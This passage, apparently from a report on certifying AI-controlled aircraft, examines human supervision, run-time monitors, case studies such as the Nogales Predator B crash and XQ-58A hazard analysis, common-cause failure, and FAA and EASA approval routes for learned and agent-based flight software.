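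Requests for the supervisor's help do not always arrive at random times. If a storm reaches all eight aircraft at once, the last one waits 140 seconds and flies 7 kilometres in that time. A design that relies on a supervisor for emergencies therefore needs to limit the number of aircraft based on the workload in the worst few minutes, rather than the average.

A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed wingmen has even less attention to spare, because the pilot also has an aircraft to fly.

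### Experiments on trust and takeover

A supervisor can have enough time and still miss a failure because the automation has been reliable. In an experiment published in 1993 by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 24 people tracked a target and managed fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80 per cent when its reliability changed every ten minutes. They did well in both cases when watching the gauges was their only task.

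The result is worrying for the supervision of reliable agents, because real failures would be far rarer than in the experiment. Training with planted failures might keep supervisors alert, but those who are also flying or managing other aircraft work in conditions close to those in which people did worst.

Human supervisors also need time to take control. In a study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.5 seconds, or 6 when the drivers had been reading, but times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Trained pilots in an emergency would probably be faster than the slowest drivers, but the range still matters more to a designer than the median. Two aircraft closing at 100 metres per second get 450 metres closer in 4.5 seconds and 2.6 kilometres closer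 in 26.

Neither experiment used real aircraft controlled by agents, so the numbers should not be used directly in a safety calculation. The 737 MAX flights, in which one crew out of three recovered, are closer to the real task in some ways, since the pilots were trained and their lives depended on the result.

### Lost link and the Predator B at Nogales

A supervisor on the ground also depends on the radio link. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot accidentally shut down the engine and then deliberately cut the link. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house (NTSB, *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*, 2007), but nobody was hurt.

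NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) sets out the sequence:

1. The pilot's console locked up, so he decided to move control to the camera operator's console beside it.
2. Both consoles had the same lever. On the pilot's console it controlled the engine's fuel valve and propeller, and on the other it controlled the camera's iris.
3. The middle position locked the iris but cut off the fuel. The pilot was in a hurry, skipped the checklist and did not match the levers before switching, so the engine stopped.
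4. He saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He had the ground transmitter switched off to start the lost-link procedure, in which the drone should climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route.
5. Without an engine the drone could not climb. It sank below the line of sight from the ground station, and nobody could reconnect.

The drone also had a satellite link, but after the engine stopped, the drone's electrical system switched that link off to save the battery. The automatic engine restart needed the satellite system, so it did not work either. The engine stoppage therefore disabled the lost-link climb, the backup link and the restart.

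A warning tone sounded, but the ground station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician thought it meant that the satellite link had failed. The pilot had flown this type of drone for only 27 hours. Customs and Border Protection had allowed him to fly it only with an instructor in the ground station, but the instructor was in another building.

The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause, with repeated console lockups, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight as contributing factors. Its recommendations included preventing accidental engine shutdowns, giving urgent faults distinct warnings, keeping enough power to control the aircraft after an engine failure, and having a backup pilot available.

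Even when it worked, the lost-link procedure could not land the drone. If nobody restored the link, the drone would fly its stored route until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The people who prepared and checked that route relied only on a satellite-image website, where some pictures were up to three years old, to confirm that the waypoints were not over populated areas. An agent that could choose a landing site would be an improvement, although air traffic controllers would find it harder to predict where the aircraft was going.

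Operators still sometimes lose their link to the aircraft. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes a January 2023 crash in California to a pilot error that caused the operator to lose the connection. The Air Force lost a drone worth $16.1 million.

### Who has control?

When several people and programs can fly an aircraft, the supervisor needs to know which one is in control. In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, using neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the hazard analysis done before the flights. The analysis used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines what could go wrong with each command and piece of feedback between people and machines.

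The test team had three kinds of protection. The aircraft restricted the size of the agent's commands and could switch the agent off if it exceeded limits on speed or altitude. The agent had learned to stay within the limits in simulation and could also switch itself off. A remote pilot could disable it at any time. Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any moment, and asked whether these protections could cope. They found three weaknesses:

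- The command limiters checked each command separately. They would not stop a dangerous combination, or a series of rolls to the left and right that grew larger each time but stayed within the limits.
- The team could not easily change the limits that switched the agent off, so it could not test this protection without flying to the real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the agent was doing. The display could show that "autonomy mode" was on when the agent was not in control.

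A pilot who misread that display might wait for the agent to correct a problem when the agent was not flying the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas recommended a clear indication of the agent's status. They judged the protections effective but imperfect, and noted that the team had to cover some gaps with test procedures because the design was already fixed.

They also show how a supervisor and an autonomous aircraft can disagree when neither has failed. The aircraft estimates the crosswind from its own sideways motion at altitude, decides that it is too strong and abandons a landing with little fuel left. The operator has a report of acceptable wind on the ground and expects the aircraft to land, so he or she does not order a forced landing in time. If the operator asks the aircraft to land again without forcing it to, it will abandon the approach again.

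### Three layers with one state report

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022; presented at AIAA SciTech 2023), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues applied the same method to a neural network with a run-time assurance system around it. They analyzed a planned test called Have Leash, in which the network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader.

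The plan had three protective layers. A safety filter would adjust the network's commands to prevent a collision or a geofence crossing. An envelope monitor would hand control to a safety pilot if quantities such as speed or angle of attack left their permitted range. The safety pilot would watch for everything else and could take over at any time.

The researchers began with five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and six hazards that could cause them. For each signal between the parts, they asked what would happen if it was wrong, missing, early, late, or lasted too long or too short a time. They then wrote requirements to prevent each dangerous case. These examples show how much they left to the pilot:

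| What could go wrong | Proposed protection |
|---|---|
| A sensor error puts the aircraft in the wrong place | the pilot compares the instruments with the view outside |
| Someone enters the separation distance in the wrong units | the display makes the units obvious, and software rejects unreasonable values |
| The filter steers into the leader's jet wash, which it has no data about | the pilot watches for it |
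| The filter cannot find a safe command | the filter alerts the pilot, who follows a contingency plan |
| The pilot is distracted or loses sight of the leader | the pilot ends the test |

The most important finding for other aircraft is that the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same state report, which contains the positions and motion of both aircraft. If the report is wrong, the network may steer towards the leader while the filter calculates that the separation is safe. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the pilot's view through the window as a separate check, and limit the test to daylight and good visibility.

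An uncrewed aircraft has no such window. A remote supervisor could watch a camera feed, but it would arrive over the link and might come from the same camera the agent uses. Removing the safety pilot would take away a backup controller and the only independent check on the state report. The design would need another independent check, such as a separate radar.

The pilot's route to the controls is not fully independent either, because in the proposed design the pilot's request to take over passes through the envelope monitor. A fault in that monitor could therefore block both its own protection and the pilot's takeover. Hobbs and colleagues require the switch that selects the controller to default to the pilot after a fault, which covers some of these cases.

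Their requirements were unfinished, and the analysis does not show that the design was safe. It is useful for finding gaps while engineers can still change the design, which Bowers and Thomas could not do with the XQ-58A.

### Why layers are worth having, and when they fail together

Different safety layers can make up for each other's weaknesses. Automatic recovery saved the unconscious F-16 student in 2016 when his instructor's radio calls could not. On the Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018, the people in the cockpit stopped an automatic function that endangered the aircraft.

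The arithmetic also looks impressive. If each layer misses one dangerous event in 1,000, and the layers fail independently, three layers together miss one in a billion. But suppose that 5 per cent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all of them:

| Number of layers | Events missed if layers are independent | Events missed with a 5 per cent shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
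| Two | 1 in a million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Three | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

The second layer is still well worth having, since it reduces the misses by a factor of about 20, but the third adds almost nothing. Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several layers, and it is the main objection to arguing that an aircraft is safe because it has many layers. The 5 per cent figure is only an example, and nobody has measured the true share for an agent-controlled aircraft.

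Designers can reduce the failures that layers share by giving each layer different sensors, software and power. The two angle-of-attack sensors on each 737 MAX that crashed disagreed by at least 20 degrees. Comparing them would have exposed the fault but not which sensor was wrong. Software could still have switched MCAS off and left the pilots to fly. Boeing's revised version compares the two sensors. On an uncrewed aircraft, switching off a function that the agent needs may leave nobody able to fly, so the aircraft would need a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

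One cause can make several sensors of the same kind fail together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles. The computers rejected the third, which was correct, and their stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. The crew later switched off some of the computers to stop the protection from acting again. To do the same, a remote supervisor would need a working link, a display of all three readings and a way to switch off the protection.

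## Routes to approval for agent-controlled aircraft

Agents weaken the premises of the argument behind DO-178C, so anyone who wants approval for an agent-controlled aircraft has to offer the regulator something in its place. Engineers and officials have proposed four options. An applicant can extend the software process to cover learning, seek certification for only the monitor and backup controller, put the agent through something like a pilot's qualification, or accept crashes in uncrewed testing and learn from them. Each option is strongest on a different part of the aircraft, so they compete less than they seem to.

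### Extending the software process to learning

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, accepts that engineers cannot trace a neural network's trained parameters to requirements. It proposes setting requirements on whatever produced the parameters and on how well the network performs on data not used in training.

EASA calls this learning assurance and draws it as a W-shaped diagram. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, describes a first half in which engineers manage the data that shape the network and a second in which they turn the trained network into flight software and verify the result. The second half should catch problems like the one in Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent, whose networks gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors.

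A network generalises if it does about as well on new inputs as on the ones it learned from. For n independent test images that played no part in training, a standard statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95 per cent confidence,

true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(3 / 2n).

With 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Shrinking it to one in 10,000 would take 150 million images. If the network makes no errors in the test, 30,000 images are enough under the 3/n rule, but networks rarely get every image right. Both limits assume that the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service. The declared operating domain is therefore central to EASA's draft, where it serves as a "proxy" for traceability. Although engineers can't trace an output to a particular rule, they can show that it occurred in conditions they had declared and tested.

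In the 2024 issue of its Concept Paper, EASA conceded that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives did not yet exist. It therefore said it would initially accept no Level A or B software items in parts that learn from labelled examples, and only Level D items in parts that learn from unlabelled ones. The industry standard has similar limits. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the seventh draft, the first issue covers only networks that learned from labelled examples, stay fixed in service and need no more than Level C. Reinforcement learning is left to a second issue, so the first would not cover the agents that flew the XQ-58A.

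Approval for aircraft that learn in flight is further off. The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Developers can put each version of a fixed network through assurance before it flies, but not a network like the one on NASA's F-15, which changed 80 times a second. The agency expects its existing regulations to be adequate for fixed networks, because the regulations require equipment to do its job and have tolerable failures, however it was built. It considers the existing software guidance inadequate, and for now works out the details with each company in project-specific issue papers.

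| Document | Latest known status | Scope and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, with responses still pending in September | covers systems that assist or cooperate with people; a second proposal will adapt the rules to each area of aviation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 2 | guidance since March 2024 | leaves out reinforcement learning and Levels A and B |
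| EASA's Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | draft of June 2026; consultation closed on 12 August | adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, but is not binding |
| FAA roadmap | first version 2024, with periodic updates planned | sets out a plan, not detailed requirements; treats learning in service as a research topic |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | draft, due on 31 December 2026 | leaves out learning in flight, reinforcement learning, Levels A and B, security and human factors |

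The dates for EASA's proposed rules come from EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA (2026) announced the consultation on Issue 3 separately. The committee for the joint standard was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December. The committee has worked since 2019 and received about 1,800 comments on the first ballot.

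Engineers who follow learning assurance carefully can still produce a dangerous network. DO-178C can also let dangerous software through, but it has a long service record and learning assurance has almost none. The committee set the ceiling to keep this unproven method away from the functions whose failure is most likely to kill people until engineers have more experience with it. This caution is sensible, but it leaves no route to approval for a network that chooses manoeuvres when a bad choice could destroy the aircraft.

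EASA's new draft would loosen the restrictions slightly. According to the unsigned summary, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. In 2024 EASA ruled out such reductions for machine-learned components until it had more experience. Rewarding a real benefit is reasonable, but the applicant would have to measure it. When accidents are already rare, this could take as much flying as measuring the failure rate.

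### Certifying only the monitor and its backup

If regulators won't approve a learned part above Level C, designers can use run-time assurance to limit the effects of its mistakes and ask the regulator to focus on the monitor and the backup.

NASA and the FAA jointly funded the study *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), which set out two certification strategies for the eCRM-001, an imaginary electric aircraft that takes off vertically. One strategy followed current practice, and the other put a monitor around the automatic landing function.

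Both strategies start from the same aircraft functions and hazards and end in a system safety assessment, but they differ in architecture, requirements and software work. Certifying only the monitor removes some work, but Peterson and colleagues had to derive and validate a separate set of requirements for the monitored version, including the combinations of horizontal and vertical speed from which the trusted controls could still recover. The study is useful as a template, but no regulator had to accept the result for a real aircraft.

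This route is difficult to apply to camera-based landing because the monitor needs its own way of locating the runway, and a second measurement good enough to land by would make the camera unnecessary. The usual solution is to use a rougher measurement for the monitor. A satellite position that might be wrong by 5 metres is poorly suited to guiding a touchdown on a narrow runway, but it can show that the aircraft is 40 metres to one side and should climb away.

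The harder objection to answer is that a monitor will miss some dangerous situations. Even if it caught 98 per cent of them, the agent would need 60 million hours of failure-free testing to meet the limit for catastrophic failures, so the regulator would still have to assess the agent. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year project, examined run-time assurance among other methods and still concluded that certification processes need significant advances.

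### Examining the agent as a pilot

A monitor cannot determine whether diverting to another airport was a good decision. Aviation already addresses this problem for human decisions by qualifying the people who make them.

The US Navy approves an aircraft and its pilot separately. Officials clear the aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it, and a commanding officer qualifies the pilot. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) describes qualifying the pilot as "largely a trust process", because the officer is trusting the pilot's judgement in conditions nobody planned for. In an autonomous aircraft, software would have to make those judgements, and Costello found no existing method for certifying it to do so.

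Costello proposed one and tried it on helicopter landings in unprepared landing zones:

1. Break down what a qualified pilot does into basic requirements.
2. Turn these into a specification of when the system may act by itself.
3. Check the specification with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One statement, for example, was that a zone is not valid if its elevation or the wind is out of limits.
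4. Give software developers a protocol of eight assessments, with 256 possible combinations of results, that keeps the aircraft within its clearance.

Costello also analysed flight tests of an autonomous landing system called AACUS/TALOS. The system landed in a field and at a mock forward base, and testers drove a golf cart into one landing zone to see whether it would break off the approach. It could do the task in controlled conditions, but not in conditions that its developers had not anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement.

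A third part of the work tried to quantify the system's awareness. Costello simulated an aircraft that locates an object with radar and an infrared sensor, and gave each sensor three levels of error in azimuth, elevation and range, for a total of 729 combinations. Costello used the results to predict the error in the combined position for a given set of sensor errors. An examiner could then set an error limit beyond which the system must not make the decision, instead of judging by impression whether it was "aware" enough.

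*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides certification into three layers: reactions, such as holding a heading; rules, such as turning right for oncoming traffic; and principles, for cases in which the rules conflict or following them would be dangerous. Engineers can test the reactions and check many of the rules with formal proof. The principles are closest to what a commanding officer judges in a pilot, and people have to agree on them before anyone can check them.

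Fisher and colleagues also argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted. A car that speeds because its belief about the limit is wrong has a fault, but one that speeds briefly to avoid a crash may not. This favours BDI agents over neural networks, because a certifier can read a BDI agent's reasons.

The FAA objects to comparing AI agents with human pilots. One of its guiding principles is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". Software fails in different ways from people, and calling it a copilot can obscure its designer's responsibility for it. A pilot who copes well with an engine failure in a test will probably also recognise a flooded runway, because people bring a lifetime of general knowledge to the cockpit. A program's success in one test is much weaker evidence of how it will do in another. A company would also install the same agent in every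 aircraft in its fleet, so they would all share its weaknesses.

Supporters can keep the examinations without using the language of pilot licensing. An agent can take thousands of simulated examinations in a night, with scenarios its developers have never seen, and the designer can remain responsible for every result. Costello's tests were useful because they exposed a weakness that would have mattered in service. But examinations can't show that an agent's failure rate is as low as one in a billion, which human pilots aren't asked to show either.

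### Accepting losses in testing

Some faults appear only in flight. After the YFQ-42A crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the US Air Force defended taking risks in testing rather than in operations. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as saying that the programme was set up to learn even from "failing forward".

For a military aircraft, this is a good argument. If testers avoid every loss, they may leave faults for crews to discover in combat, when people depend on the aircraft. The test programme mostly risks money and time, and the Air Force had also reduced the risk of delay somewhat by using two manufacturers. An exercise with the other manufacturer's jet went ahead in the week of the crash.

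A fault that causes a crash once in 1,000 flights had only about a 4 per cent chance of appearing in the YFQ-42A autopilot's roughly 43 flights, so most faults this rare would go undetected in testing and still be present in operations.

The argument also depends on how many people are below the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft crashes once in 100,000 flight hours and the wreckage kills everyone in an area of 500 square metres. Over desert with one person per square kilometre, it would cause an average of one death every 200 million hours. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it would cause one every 40,000 hours. To match the death rate over the desert, the aircraft over the city could crash only once in 500 million hours. This calculation ignores the protection that buildings give and the risk of hitting an airliner, which could kill hundreds of people.

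When a parcel company tests aircraft over a town, the residents have not agreed to take part, and most would gain little from the test. An air force can order its own staff to take a risk, keep everyone else out of a test range and decide that the military benefit is worth a lost jet, but a parcel company can't decide for a town that the benefit of a test is worth the risk.

Civil regulators accept a limited version of the policy. The FAA's "safety continuum" allows more risk for experimental flights and small drones than for scheduled passenger flights, and the agency wants companies to gain experience with AI there first. For small uncrewed aircraft, it suggests Level D may be enough even for systems that could lead to loss of control. Hours flown by small drones over farmland provide useful evidence about a vision network or a set of rules, but little about how either handles heavy traffic,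 because the drones rarely meet any.

### One cargo aircraft

An uncrewed turboprop carrying parcels between regional airports would eventually need all of this evidence. In this example, a rule-based agent chooses the route, avoids traffic and decides when to divert. A vision network finds the runway, and a supervisor watches from the ground.

| Route | Evidence about the agent | Evidence about the vision network |
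|---|---|---|
| Extended software process | a requirement behind every rule; proofs about how the rules interact | records of data and training; tests across the declared conditions; an analysis showing that its failures are no worse than major |
| Monitor and backup | measurable limits for terrain, traffic and airspace; proof that the monitor acts in time | a second measurement of position; a tested climb away from the runway; fuel to try again |
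| Pilot-style examination | results from unseen scenarios; a recorded reason for each decision | the point at which poor images must end the approach |
| Accepting test losses | a record of flights and losses on remote routes | recorded approaches, including failed ones, from those routes |

EASA's categories may not fit the agent well. According to the unsigned summary, the new draft separates programs with every rule written into the code from symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from stored knowledge. An agent built on Soar, which treats its rules as data, looks closer to symbolic AI. Two agents with the same rules could therefore face different requirements if one has them written into its code and the other stores them as data.

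The number of aircraft per supervisor also matters, because EASA's first proposed rules cover cooperation between a human and AI but not advanced automation. If one person watches one aircraft and can override it at any moment, EASA would probably class the system as cooperation. If the same person supervises eight aircraft and steps in only when an alert sounds, the system looks more like advanced automation.

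The network can't use the first route alone, because although missing a runway may only mean another approach, mistaking a road for a runway could destroy the aircraft. To keep such an error at Level C, the designers have to add the independent position check from the second route. If that check wrongly rejects one good approach in 50, and the aircraft has fuel for three attempts, it will reject all three about once in 125,000 flights, provided the errors are independent. But a low sun that confuses the camera will still be there on the second and third attempts, so the agent needs to recognise the pattern and divert early. The pilot-style examination should test that decision.

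Operators could collect much of the landing evidence without risking an aircraft. EASA's draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. The network could process images on crewed cargo flights while the pilots landed as usual. Twenty aircraft each making four landings a day would record 30,000 approaches in just over a year, enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000 if there were no failures. But because the pilots would keep the aircraft on course, these flights would not test how the network performs after its own errors push the aircraft off course. Uncrewed flights over remote areas could test that next.

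### What civil regulators have approved

The best-known civil approvals are for software whose behaviour people programmed, or for operations in which a failure endangers few people. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland on a light aircraft, the Piper M600. If the pilot is incapacitated, Autoland chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, then flies there and lands. This is similar to what an agent does, but Autoland is conventional software, designed for an emergency that would otherwise usually end in a crash.

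Regulators have also certified pilotless aircraft. The FAA certified the Matternet M2, a small delivery drone, in 2022. In 2023 China's regulator certified the EH216-S, a two-seat passenger aircraft with no pilot on board. The EH216-S follows preset routes under supervision from the ground, so it needs little of the judgement that makes agents hard to approve. In 2024 the FAA allowed Amazon to fly its MK30 drone beyond its operators' sight. That permission covered a particular operation and did not establish that the drone's vision software would be acceptable on an airliner.

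The FAA's roadmap also lists the standards for ACAS X as an existing use of machine learning in aviation. This is a somewhat loose use of the term, because engineers can inspect the tables that hold the system's advisories.

In 2023 the FAA accepted a certification plan from Reliable Robotics, a company automating a small Cessna cargo aircraft. The plan describes how the company will show that its system is safe, so the FAA's acceptance does not mean that the system has been shown to be safe.

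The two main regulators, the FAA and EASA, are trying to align their work. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that their leaders will hold regular reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. One finalist in an aviation AI competition at EASA's September 2026 conference was a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options. The company said that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".
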